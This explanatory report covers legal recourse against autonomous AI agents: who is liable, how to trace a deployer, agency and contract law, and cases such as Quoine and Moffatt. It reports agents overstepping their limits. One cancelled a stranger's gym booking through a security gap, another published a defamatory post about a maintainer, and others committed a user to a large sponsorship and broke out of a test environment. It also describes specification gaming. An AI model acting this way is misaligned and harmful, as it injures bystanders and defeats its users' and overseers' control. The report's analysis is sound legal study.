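# How a person harmed by an autonomous AI agent can get recourse

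## What counts as harm by an AI agent, and what is recourse?

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to pursue a goal, taking actions through tools, websites or accounts with little human involvement. People and companies use agents to book appointments, buy goods, answer customers, screen job applicants and run other software. Some of these actions harm people, including people who never chose to use an agent. Recourse is any way for a harmed person to have the agent's action reviewed, stopped, corrected or undone, or to be compensated for the harm. It can come from a company's complaints desk, a regulator or a court. Most of the relevant law is older than AI agents and covers contracts, civil wrongs, consumer protection, data protection and discrimination.

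### How an agent works and who stands behind it

Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text that produces text in response to text. To make an agent, a builder adds parts that a simple chatbot lacks. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists these parts. Instructions set the agent's role and limits, and memory holds information from earlier work. Tools are connections that let the model's output change a file, send a message or make a payment. Most agents also have controls, such as a rule that a human must approve certain actions, and logs that record what happened.

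The agent then runs in a loop. Software sends the model the goal and current information, such as the text of a web page. The model outputs the next step, such as a request to open Tuesday's timetable. A tool carries out that step, and the software returns the result to the model. The loop repeats until the model outputs a message that the task is complete, or until a preset limit or a human stops it. Because no programmer writes the sequence of steps in advance, a short request can lead to actions that nobody foresaw when making it.

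How much damage an agent can do depends on its action-space and its autonomy, which IMDA treats separately. The action-space is what the agent's tools and permissions allow it to do. An agent that can only read a calendar cannot delete an entry, while one that operates an ordinary web browser has a very wide action-space, since it can click and type wherever a person could. Autonomy is the agent's freedom to choose steps without a human's approval. It ranges from a human approving every action to a human checking actions afterward.

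An AI agent can cause harm even when no user is malicious. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes "specification gaming", in which an agent reaches its goal through a shortcut that defeats the goal's purpose. In its example, an agent told to keep a computer system running as much as possible might switch off security updates because they require a restart.

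An agent usually involves several parties. A model developer trains the model, and an agent builder (often a different company) writes the software around it. The deployer puts the agent to work and sets its permissions. The user is the person whose task the agent is carrying out; someone who runs an agent at home is both user and deployer. The agent also acts on websites and systems that belong to other people and may be poorly secured. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* adds the cloud provider that hosts the model to those who may share responsibility.

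### The fitness-class case

On 10 August 2026, Australia's ABC News reported what may be the country's first known autonomous cyber attack, on a gym's booking system. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* retells the story by the ABC's Cam Wilson and Rhiannon Hobbins. A man named Andrew, who works for a company that sells AI products, asked his agent to book him into a popular class. The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, using Anthropic's model Claude. It found that it could book classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew was fourth on a waitlist and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent replied that it had already cancelled the first person's reservation as a test, and that the cancellation had gone through.

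When a program asked to make a reservation or join a waitlist, the booking system checked that the request was for the program's own user, but it didn't check this for cancellations. So when Andrew told the agent to undo the change, the system refused to put the other person back, and that person would have to rejoin at the end of the queue. Nobody appears to have told them, and the agent had only a string of letters and numbers to identify them. Andrew did have the agent write to the gym's software provider about the missing check.

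Accounts differ on whether the cancellation came before or after Andrew asked about moving up, which could matter a good deal for liability. The Next Web puts it before his request, while Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) puts it after. The security researcher Florian Roth blamed the request itself, since the gym offered no legitimate way to jump the queue. Australian Signals Directorate (2026), in a notice based on the ABC's report, said the user had not explicitly approved the removal. The public story comes largely from Andrew and the agent's messages to him. The software provider told the ABC that it does not discuss specific security matters, and Anthropic did not respond, so the break-in remains an allegation.

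The case is legally hard, even though only a place in a queue was at stake. The person who was removed had not chosen to deal with an agent, had no agreement with Andrew, Anthropic or the makers of OpenClaw, and had no reason to suspect any of them. Suppose this person wants the place back.

### Four positions a harmed person can be in

The law that applies depends heavily on how the harmed person came into contact with the agent.

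The agent's own user normally has an agreement with whoever supplied it. If Andrew's agent had bought him a year's gym membership by mistake, he would look first to that agreement, consumer law and payment rules. A customer of the deployer, such as a traveller who gets a wrong answer about refunds from an airline's agent, has a contract with the deployer and can often rely on what the agent told them. Whittaker explains in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that under English law a company will generally be liable for careless misstatements by a chatbot that it presented as communicating on its behalf.

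A person the agent makes a decision about, such as a rejected job applicant, may have no contract at all. In that case, the rules against discrimination and on the use of personal data apply to how the decision was made. *Toward empowering AI governance with redress mechanisms* (Pi and Proctor, 2025) describes a 2021 case in which an Amsterdam court ordered the ride-hailing company Ola to explain to its drivers the logic of an automated system of penalties and deductions.

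A stranger has no contract to rely on and no decision to contest, so relies mainly on tort, the law of civil wrongs other than breach of contract. Lavy, Munden and colleagues set out the English position in *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, written for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body, in July 2026. Whittaker, who belonged to the expert group behind that statement, says in summary that contract will generally allocate liability among the companies in the supply chain, and that where there is no contract the main route is negligence, liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care.

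One person can hold two of these positions. The removed gym-goer is a stranger to Andrew but a customer of the gym, and may have an easier complaint against the gym for running an insecure booking system than against Andrew, whose agent exploited it. That depends on what, if anything, the gym's terms promise about a waitlist.

### Which harms the law recognises

*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), Interface's policy brief on liability for AI agents, explains that tort typically requires material damage, so being worse off is not enough to win a claim. Wrong purchases by an agent fit that requirement fairly well, but other harms fit badly. The violation of a fundamental right may cause no material damage. Lost earnings from a job that an applicant never got are pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not follow from injury to a person or damage to property. In the United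 States, as Pi and Proctor note, a claimant must also show a concrete and particular injury that has happened or is imminent, which is difficult when a system slightly lowers many people's chances.

The lost waitlist place ranks near the bottom of any such scale. It involves no injury, no property damage and perhaps no financial loss. Most people would still say that someone wronged the person who lost it.

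### Forms of recourse, and the legal words for them

Recourse takes five main forms. Review means that someone, preferably a human with the power to change the result, looks at the act again. Reversal undoes the act. British exam boards, for example, withdrew grades that an algorithm had assigned and went back to teachers' assessments, although Pi and Proctor point out that this did not make up for the distress or opportunities lost in the meantime. Correction repairs a record or removes data that should not be there. Finland's data protection ombudsman, for instance, ordered the erasure of personal data after police used Clearview AI's facial-recognition software without proper safeguards. An order to stop prevents a repeat. Financial compensation covers harm that cannot be undone, as when the Dutch government paid €30,000 to families wrongly accused of benefits fraud by an algorithm.

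A harmed person can get some forms of recourse by asking for them or by going to an ombudsman, an independent official who settles complaints without a trial. The rest require a civil claim, in which one person (the claimant, or plaintiff in American usage) asks a court for a remedy against another (the defendant). In a prosecution, by contrast, the state seeks to punish the defendant. Damages are money a court orders a defendant to pay in compensation. An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it, and a defendant who disobeys it risks punishment.

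The claimant normally has the burden of proof, which is the duty to convince the court. In a civil case in England or the United States, the claimant must usually show that their version is more likely true than not. In negligence, the claimant must show that the defendant's lack of reasonable care caused the harm. Under strict liability, the claimant doesn't have to show carelessness, but the law reserves it for particular situations such as abnormally dangerous activities. Vicarious liability makes one party legally responsible for another's wrong, as an employer is for an employee's.

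No legal system now lets a person sue the AI agent itself. The law classes AI systems as objects "everywhere that laws have ruled on the matter", according to *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025). Idaho, North Dakota and Utah passed statutes against AI personhood between 2022 and 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds Tennessee to the list. Supporters of AI personhood point to companies, which are legal persons that own property, sign contracts and answer for harm. Some scholars think a similar status would create incentives for agents to act safely, and Alexander and colleagues argue that the law will become incoherent if it keeps classing some advanced future systems as objects. But unless someone had to fund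 or insure the agent, a victim who won in court would collect nothing from it, while the companies behind it blamed the agent.

### Five steps from harm to remedy

To get any remedy, the harmed person has to notice the harm, find the responsible party, have a legal claim, prove it and collect. Pi and Proctor divide the process slightly differently, into four steps that end with receiving and responding to a decision. Their evidence consists of individual cases, so it can show where people get stuck but not how many do.

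Many people never seek recourse because they do not know that software was involved. Pittsburgh began using a predictive policing algorithm in February 2017, but the public learned of it only in October 2018, from a paper by university researchers. Sometimes the harm is visible only across many cases. The tutoring company iTutorGroup's hiring software rejected more than 200 qualified applicants because of their age, but each applicant saw only one rejection, which is ordinary. The removed gym-goer may well have noticed the missing place and blamed a glitch.

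Finding the responsible party is harder with agents than with most products. Interface describes a "many hands problem", in which so many companies contribute to a system that it is hard to blame any single contribution. The problem gets worse when agents pass tasks to other agents. The gym-goer would first need to learn that an agent had acted, and then whose agent it was.

Once a harmed person has identified a party, they need to know whether the law gives them a claim against it. Hayden Delaney, a technology lawyer interviewed by the ABC, said the user, the designer of the agent software, the model's developer and even the operator of the vulnerable booking system might be liable. The Next Web reports that he thinks the answer depends on what the user authorised, which risks anyone could reasonably have anticipated and whether the conduct took place in trade or commerce. He called this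 an unknown area of Australian law.

A person with a decent claim may still give up. Complaint desks can be obstructive. When a user published a troubling exchange with a chatbot run by the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, one of the charity's vice-presidents accused her of lying, but later retracted the accusation. Pi and Proctor also cite European surveys in which some consumers, especially older, less educated and widowed people, appeared reluctant to go to court however large their loss.

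Proving harm is difficult because the other side usually holds the evidence. Teachers in Houston who suspected that an algorithm had misjudged their work could not check, because its developer, the SAS Institute, treated the method as a trade secret. But a claimant does not always need to know how the system works. The law professor Anat Lior told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may reasonably infer fault from that alone. The gym case may be similar, since a stranger cancelling someone else's booking looks wrong without further explanation. However, the strongest evidence that an agent cancelled it is a set of WhatsApp messages to Andrew.

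A person who wins a claim may still struggle to collect if the defendant has no money, no insurance or no presence in the country. Suing over a small loss, such as a place on a gym's waitlist, makes little sense because it may cost more than the loss is worth. The fitting remedy for the lost place is reversal. The gym could presumably restore it at almost no cost if the person found out what had happened and complained, and the staff believed them.

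## How can a person find out whose agent it was?

In February 2026 an AI agent published an article attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a popular software library for drawing charts. Shambaugh had already worked out that he was dealing with an AI agent, but he could not find out whose it was. Without knowing that, a harmed person has nobody to complain to or sue.

### The Shambaugh case

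The dispute began on GitHub, the site where matplotlib keeps its code. Willison (2026) recounts that an account named crabby-rathbun proposed a small speed improvement and Shambaugh closed the proposal. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that he did so because matplotlib wants a human involved in every new contribution and he had set this task aside for beginners to practice on. The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun and ran on OpenClaw, the program behind the gym case, replied with a link to a blog post of about 1,100 words that accused him of prejudice. Shambaugh considers the post defamatory. About a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had followed a link directly to its blog.

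Nobody claimed the agent, so Shambaugh asked for help studying its activity. A reader, Robert Lehmann, showed him how to extract its activity record from GitHub. Shambaugh found that the agent had worked day and night for 59 hours and had published the article eight hours in. This was good evidence that software was running the account, but it didn't help identify the owner. He then asked everyone running an OpenClaw agent to check whether this one was theirs. To rule out impostors, he asked the owner to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts.

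The deployer came forward anonymously and described the agent as a social experiment in contributing to scientific software. They said they sent it only short messages, did not order the attack and did not read the article before it appeared. They did not explain why they left the agent running for six days afterwards. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that its deployer ordered or approved the article, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it or prompted it in an ordinary chat. He had only GitHub's activity logs to test these estimates against.

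The deployer's name never became public. Shambaugh found some clues to the person's location and background but kept them to himself because he did not want a witch hunt. He asked the deployer to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account became inactive. Most of what he learned about the agent's set-up came from the deployer's voluntary confession, which a deployer who expected a lawsuit would have had good reason not to make.

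### Asking a court for the name

Someone in Shambaugh's position who wanted to sue would start with the companies whose services the agent used. In the United States, a claimant can sue an unnamed "John Doe" and ask the judge for permission to send those companies a subpoena, a binding demand for information. They may have an email address for the account and the IP addresses (numbers that identify internet connections) used to access it. If these don't reveal a name, the claimant can then subpoena the email company or internet provider, which may be able to match them to a paying customer. English courts can make a Norwich Pharmacal order, which compels someone innocently involved in wrongdoing to disclose who committed it.

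The US Constitution protects anonymous speech, so American judges do not grant such requests automatically. In *Dendrite v. Doe* (2001), a New Jersey appeal court required the claimant to try to notify the speaker, set out the exact statements at issue and produce evidence for each part of the claim. The judge then weighs the strength of the case against the speaker's interest in staying anonymous. Other states use variants of this test. It is unclear how much protection deployers deserve for an article they say they neither wrote nor read.

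The claimant has to pay lawyers' fees for each application before the real dispute begins, and in England normally also covers the costs of the company that hands over the information. The search can also fail. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that IP addresses can change and that several people can share one.

Rathbun's deployer switched between models from several companies, so no single company saw everything the agent did. This makes the agent's conduct harder to reconstruct, but it may make the deployer easier to identify, since any company that charged for its model probably has a billing record.

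Large companies can also depend on a deployer to admit that an agent was theirs. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, announced that a swarm of AI agents had broken into part of its systems. Five days later, OpenAI reported that the agents were its own and had escaped from a test environment, according to the American law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The newsletter AI Frontiers warns that future attackers may be harder to trace. Victims cannot collect damages from a person they cannot find, but a platform can still take down a hostile article without knowing who is behind it. The newsletter therefore goes slightly too far when it argues that people harmed by untraceable agents have no recourse.

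### What an identifier has to identify

An agent identifier is a verifiable label that links an AI agent, or one running copy of it, to a responsible person or company. It is usually compared to a car number plate. A pedestrian can report the plate without knowing the driver, and the owner can then be looked up in a registry.

With agents, it is less clear what the label should identify. In the gym case, the model was Claude, the product was OpenClaw, the running copy was the one on Andrew's account, and the person behind it was Andrew. A label reading "Claude" would have been almost useless to the removed gym-goer for finding Andrew, because a vast number of people use the same model. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes labelling the running copy, which it calls an instance and which roughly corresponds to one user's chat session. The identifier has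 one code for the system and another for the instance. It can also include or link to other information, such as the deployer's name, safety documents or earlier incidents.

However, agents can copy themselves quickly. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical user in 2030 who lets an agent improve a slow internet connection. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself and consults other companies' agents, and one of them connects the house to a defence contractor's network. By the time the FBI arrives, some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the copy that approved the connection. The paper uses "thin" identity to mean a reliable tie between each AI action and a human, and compares it to the rules that make banks check who their customers are. Thin identity gives the law a person to start with, though that person may not be liable.

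To deal with copies, Chan and colleagues (2024) propose linking each agent's identifier to those of the agents that created it and those it creates. In their example, a user has an agent make scam phone calls, and the agent hands the work to sub-agents at several companies. The telephone company records each sub-agent's identifier. When victims complain, investigators follow the links back to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that police might identify the user anyway by tracing IP addresses, so in this case the benefit may only be speed, and that a user could break the chain, for instance by copying text by hand from one agent into another.

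### How a signature and a delegation record work

*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) divides tracing a harm to a defendant into two steps: connecting the action to an agent, and connecting the agent to a person or company.

A digital signature can link an action to an agent. The agent's software keeps a secret number, the private key, and shares a matching public key. Before sending a request such as "cancel this booking", the software uses the private key to compute a signature from the exact text. The gym's computer then checks the signature with the public key. The check fails if anyone has altered the request or signed it with another key, so a valid signature is strong evidence that whoever controlled the private key sent the cancellation.

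A cryptographic key does not reveal who controls it, so someone has to verify a person's identity and record that the key belongs to that person's agent. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing this with the technology behind "sign in with Google" buttons. The user logs in to an identity provider, a service that confirms people's identities to other websites, and registers the agent there. The user then signs a delegation token, a small digital document that refers to both the user's identity record and the agent's. The token sets out what the agent may do and when its permission expires. A website that receives a request from the agent can check these records with the provider before letting the agent act.

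If the gym had used such a system, it could have held a record tying the cancellation to Andrew. A token limited to Andrew's own bookings might also have prevented the harm, but only if the gym's software had checked permissions when cancelling, which it didn't. How useful the record is to a victim depends on how carefully the provider checked the user's identity. South and colleagues allow the token to be based on an ordinary email account, and a claimant who finds only an email address must again seek court orders.

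Today's login systems fit agents badly. OAuth, the standard that lets one app use another on a person's behalf, assumes that a human is present to consent and that permission passes only once, from one service to another, but agents act hours later and hand tasks on. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of the standards, explains that developers often let the agent reuse its user's own credentials, so that the website cannot tell them apart, or give it a key that gives access to far too much. The survey found no widely used token that carries a verifiable record of a whole chain of delegation. For a stranger harmed by an agent using its user's credentials, though, the log still leads to the user, even if it wrongly shows that the user pressed "cancel".

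An organisation's own records may also fail to show whose agent it was. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that act through an account shared by several people or linked to none, and agents that serve many people without recording whose task they were doing. It proposes giving each agent its own lasting identifier and a named owner, using existing technology. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) proposes that developers build the systems that issue credentials and that deployers keep those credentials up to date. It also calls for clear rules for agents that keep running after the session in which a user authorised them, since an old permission may no longer reflect what anyone wants.

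### Who may look up the person behind the agent

The main objection to these measures is that they could end anonymity for everyone who uses an agent. A whistleblower might use one to send documents, and a person with a stalker might use one to shop. Chan and colleagues' 2025 paper acknowledges that weaker anonymity could endanger people, deter whistleblowers and discourage new ideas. The 2024 paper adds that hackers could steal the database linking agents to users, or governments could force companies to give them access to it.

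An agent could be linked to a person without making the person's name public. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only to someone who shows a good reason, much as internet providers hand over customer details in criminal investigations. The 2025 paper leaves open who may request a name and on what conditions. That question is crucial for a harmed person, because an intermediary that releases names only to the police is of little use to someone with a civil claim.

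China has built the most ambitious version. In the system that He and colleagues describe, the Ministry of Public Security knows the person's identity but not which agent is theirs. The State Information Center, another government body, knows which pseudonym goes with the agent but not the person behind it. Websites and other businesses learn neither. A legal authority has to compel both bodies to disclose what they know before it can identify the person behind an agent. The researchers, some of whom work for organisations that run the system, admit that it has no mathematical safeguard against a state that decides to do this. The design therefore protects a deployer's identity much better from companies than from the government. The researchers planned a public launch for the third quarter of 2026, and their paper reports no results from use.

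Even a perfect lookup may identify someone other than the person at fault. He and colleagues warn of straw principals, people who lend their identity to an agent that someone else controls.

### What agents disclose today

Most of this infrastructure is missing. The November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* said that agent identity schemes were at an early stage and that it was unclear whether they would work at scale. The AI Agent Index, an early 2026 academic survey of 30 prominent agents, found that most had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI.

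Some companies have started to sign their agents' web traffic. Under Web Bot Auth, a company publishes a public key and its agent signs each request to a website, so the website can tell the real agent from an imitation. OpenAI has signed its ChatGPT agent's requests since 2025. The signature identifies the company that runs the product but not the customer whose task the agent was doing, so a victim would still have to get the customer's name from the company. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper in February 2026 on applying existing identity standards to agents.

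*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that technical progress of this kind does not establish who is legally responsible for an agent or whether anyone validly granted it authority. Current protocols can establish only that an agent exists and that some system gave it access. The paper promotes its own design for an independent registry that would tie every agent to an identified legal person, but the distinction between access and legal responsibility holds without it. For example, an access record might show that a company's shared account let an agent in, but not whether the company, its software supplier or a customer is responsible for what followed.

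### "This is an AI" and "this is who answers for it"

So far, the law has mostly focused on making sure people know when they are dealing with a machine. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, whose main disclosure duty has applied since August 2026, requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. It also requires deployers to label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The Act does not count people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes as deployers, so the labelling duty may not apply to a hobbyist's agent.

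American state laws are narrower. California bans using an undisclosed bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. Utah and Maine have disclosure rules aimed mainly at businesses that deal with consumers. None of these laws gives a harmed stranger a general right to learn the deployer's name.

A duty to disclose that an agent is AI would have done little for Shambaugh, who already knew it was. Discussing Article 50 in a 2024 paper, Chan and colleagues note that someone can know they are interacting with an AI system without knowing which one. Disclosure does put people on their guard, and it would have given the removed gym-goer a reason to look for an agent. But it leads to a defendant only if it comes with a traceable identifier.

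The lawsuit *Amazon v. Perplexity* concerns nearly the reverse situation. Amazon knew whose accounts were being used, but complained that it could not see when software was using them. It sued in November 2025, alleging that an agent in Perplexity's Comet browser shopped in customers' Amazon accounts while passing itself off as an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity argued that an agent acting for a customer may do what the customer may do. In March 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order made before trial, against the agent's use of customers' accounts, but the federal appeals court put the order on hold later that month. Amazon's suit also relied on laws against unauthorised access to computers, which protect website owners and give little help to a bystander harmed by a disguised agent.

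Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act (S. 5051) would go further than disclosure. Warner released a draft in June 2026, which CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* (2026) described as a plan for a federal registry of trusted agents. He introduced the bill on 21 July, and it was pending before the Senate Commerce Committee when Davis Wright Tremaine analysed it that month. Large platforms would have to let users send agents to act for them, and could not shut out rival companies' agents. In return, companies that provide such agents would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, which could remove them from the register for breaking the rules. NIST would choose or develop standards for verifying an agent's identity, its registration and the permission its user had given. Providers would also have to keep auditable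 records.

A register of providers would at least give a stranger harmed by an agent a company to contact. But the bill's duties of care and loyalty protect the agent's own user, and it does not settle who pays when an agent exceeds its instructions. The bill also assumes that agents enter a platform through a separate access point built for them, and does not deal with an agent that takes over a user's browser and acts as the user, as Amazon accuses Comet of doing. Its assumption that consumers get their agents from a provider is a poor fit for agents like Rathbun, which one person assembled from open-source software and several companies' models.

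### Forged identifiers and agents run at home

A criminal could steal someone's identifier and use it for spam or fraud. Chan and colleagues' 2024 paper lists three attacks that a trustworthy system has to stop: altering an identifier on its way to the recipient, inventing one in another company's name, and attaching a genuine one to a different agent. Existing techniques such as encrypted connections and digital signatures help against all three, although each has known weaknesses. Chan and colleagues worry most about false accusations against people who lack the money or expertise to show that the system is wrong. They conclude that an identifier should never be the only evidence. This protects innocent people, but a claimant with a matching identifier may still need other proof.

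Agents that people run on their own computers are harder to trace. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has released the trained model itself, and run it without an account at an AI company. There may be no billing record to subpoena and no company to attach an identifier. Shambaugh makes this point and calls for rules that make ownership traceable and that platforms must enforce.

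Platforms could press people to identify their agents, since even an agent run from home needs other people's services to do much. A bank could require an identifier for large payments, and a telephone company could require one before connecting calls. Chan and colleagues suggest that home users get identifiers from a service modelled on Let's Encrypt, which issues security certificates to websites automatically. They propose that services take measures such as limiting how fast agents without identifiers can make requests, rather than shut them all out. Under that approach, GitHub might have slowed Rathbun down but would not have excluded it.

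Arbel and colleagues propose that AI agents act through a new kind of company with an identifiable human owner. The company's contracts and payments would have no legal effect unless they carried its digital certificate, which gives anyone using an agent for business a strong reason to make it traceable. The proposal does less for strangers harmed by an agent, because an agent can publish an insult or cancel someone's booking without a valid contract, and someone who plans to do harm will not bother with a certificate.

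In extreme cases, there may be nobody to trace. AI Frontiers raises the possibility of agents that run themselves on poorly monitored computers with no human in charge. An identifier could still help services recognise and block such an agent, but the person it harmed would have to look for someone else to hold responsible, such as whoever released it or left the computer unguarded.

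## When does the law treat an AI agent's act as someone else's act?

Even after learning that the agent was Andrew's, the removed gym-goer could hold him responsible only under a legal rule that treats the cancellation as Andrew's act or makes him liable for it anyway. The law has long had such rules for people who act through other people. Courts readily hold companies to the contracts and statements that their software produces, but they have much less precedent for cases where software harms a stranger in a way that nobody ordered.

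### How one person's act becomes another's

In law, an agent is a person who acts for someone else, called the principal. The standard American account is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of judge-made law by the judges, lawyers and professors of the American Law Institute. Under its definition, both must consent to the arrangement, and the agent must act under the principal's control.

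Actual authority covers what the principal told the agent to do and whatever else the agent reasonably believes the principal wants. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, give the example of a boss who tells an assistant to get an urgent document to another city by nine the next morning. The assistant picks a $150 courier although the postal service charges $75. Since the boss was in a hurry and set no limit, the assistant probably had authority to spend the money. In Riedl and Desai (2025), *AI Agents and the Law*, the boss sets a $100 limit, and an assistant who spends $150 may have to pay the extra $50 personally.

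Apparent authority protects an outsider who deals with the agent. It arises when the principal's own words or conduct lead the outsider to reasonably believe that the agent has authority. For example, a shop that puts someone behind the till must honour a sale even if it had privately told that person not to sell the item. Under ratification, a principal who learns that an agent exceeded its authority and accepts the result, for instance by keeping the goods, is treated as if it had given permission at the start.

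Those rules matter most for deals. For injuries, the important rule is vicarious liability, which makes an employer liable for wrongs an employee commits within the scope of employment, however careful the employer was. That scope can include acts the employer has forbidden. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus* (1862), a bus driver pulled across the road to block a rival company's bus, which his employer had expressly forbidden. The English court still held the company liable because he was doing its work at the time. An employer is not liable if the employee was on a "frolic", meaning a substantial departure from the job for the employee's own purposes, but remains liable during a minor departure, or "detour". The rule normally does not cover independent contractors, such as plumbers, who decide for themselves how to do the work.

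### Why a program cannot be a legal agent

The *Restatement* treats computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", not as agents. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, points out that the *Restatement*'s drafters qualified this with the words "at present" and cited only one article in support. Legal scholars disagree about whether to keep the rule. Its critics argue that agency law has always dealt with agents who use their own judgment and sometimes disobey. A possible compromise is to apply more of agency law as software becomes more autonomous. But the law professor Simon Chesterman objects that agency law stops being useful at exactly that point, because a principal is not liable for acts beyond the agent's authority.

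More fundamentally, agency law fits AI agents badly because software cannot consent to work for anyone and has nothing to lose. The law disciplines human agents partly by making them pay, as with the assistant's extra $50, but an AI agent has no money. Desai and Riedl describe a similar rule that makes agents personally liable on a contract if they hide that they are working for someone else, so the outsider always has somebody to sue. An outsider who unknowingly deals with an AI agent can sue only the hidden user, who may be as hard to find as the owner of the agent that attacked Shambaugh.

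*AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, argues that current AI agents cannot reliably perform any of the duties of loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience that a legal agent owes the principal. One of its examples is an agent that reset an entire mail server to delete one email. This unreliability is a good reason for users to be cautious, but it matters less to a stranger's claim, because these duties protect the principal. An employer can still be liable to people injured by a disloyal and careless human employee.

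If a program is treated as its deployer's instrument, the deployer is still bound by contracts made through it, just as someone who signs a contract with a pen is bound. In tort, however, a person who uses an instrument is generally liable only for their own carelessness or intent. Treating the program as an instrument can therefore help a customer enforce a contract with the deployer, while a stranger harmed by the program may have to prove that the deployer did something wrong.

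### Contracts that software makes

Courts have long accepted that a company can be bound by what its computer does. In 1972, a US federal appeals court held State Farm to an insurance policy that its computer had reinstated by mistake, reasoning that a computer does only what people have programmed it to do.

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law that every US state except New York has adopted, gave contracts made by programs a clearer legal basis. Under section 14, two parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract with each other even if no human knew of their actions or looked at the terms. A program and a human can also form one. The Act uses "electronic agent" to mean any automated program that acts without a person's review, but this does not make the program a legal agent. The official comments call such a program a tool of the person who uses it. They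 also anticipate programs that act autonomously, and leave it to the courts to adapt.

Section 14 removes the objection that no human agreed to the particular deal. It does not cover cases where the software goes beyond its user's instructions, although a separate UETA rule lets people undo certain errors. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) recounts a case that the *New York Times* reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. When he said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him from the event, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

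No court ruled on whether Heyneman owed the rest. If a human assistant had made the deal, he could have argued that nobody would read a request for meetings as permission to spend $31,000. The other party would then have needed to show apparent authority, based on something Heyneman himself had said or done. If the AI agent was only his instrument, it is less clear that he could use this argument, because an instrument has no authority to exceed. The instrument view may therefore bind a user to deals that agency law would not, which helps the other party.

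Some rules of contract law also depend on what a party knew, and software doesn't know things in the legal sense. Singapore's highest court faced this problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), which IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) discusses at length. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and failed to update some security credentials, which cut its system off from outside market prices. As a result, a program run by B2C2, a trading firm, sold Ethereum for Bitcoin on the exchange at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued.

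Quoine relied on the rule that a party cannot enforce a deal it knew the other side had made by mistake. The majority asked what the programmer of B2C2's software knew when he wrote it. He did not know of any mistake, so the trades stood. The dissenting judge would have asked whether any reasonable trader who saw what was happening would have recognised a gross error.

Both programs in *Quoine* were deterministic, meaning they always responded to the same inputs in the same way. The majority's test made sense for them because the programmer had decided in advance how the software would trade. With an AI agent, the people who trained the model know nothing about the deal, and the user may have typed only one sentence. IMDA warns that a company could then escape responsibility by saying its agent behaved unexpectedly. The dissenting judge's test avoids this problem but makes it harder for businesses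 to predict which automated deals a court will uphold.

### What a chatbot tells a customer

The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt looked for a flight on the airline's website. The chatbot told him that he could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying his ticket, even after travelling, but its answer linked to a page that said the discount was not available after travel. Moffatt bought his tickets and applied for the discount, and Air Canada refused.

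He brought a claim in British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims online. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information given by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Rivers held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

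Moffatt won a claim for negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement that causes someone who reasonably relies on it to lose money. Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and Rivers saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of its website against another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

The ruling does not bind any court, and Air Canada defended itself poorly. For example, it did not produce the contract terms it relied on. Rivers found that the company had been careless in the information it gave a customer. He did not find that the chatbot had authority to change the price, although Riedl and Desai describe it as having authorised a lower fare. His reasoning therefore helps people who relied on what a deployer's software told them, but not Shambaugh or the removed gym-goer, who did not rely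 on anything an agent said.

### The argument for treating deployers like employers

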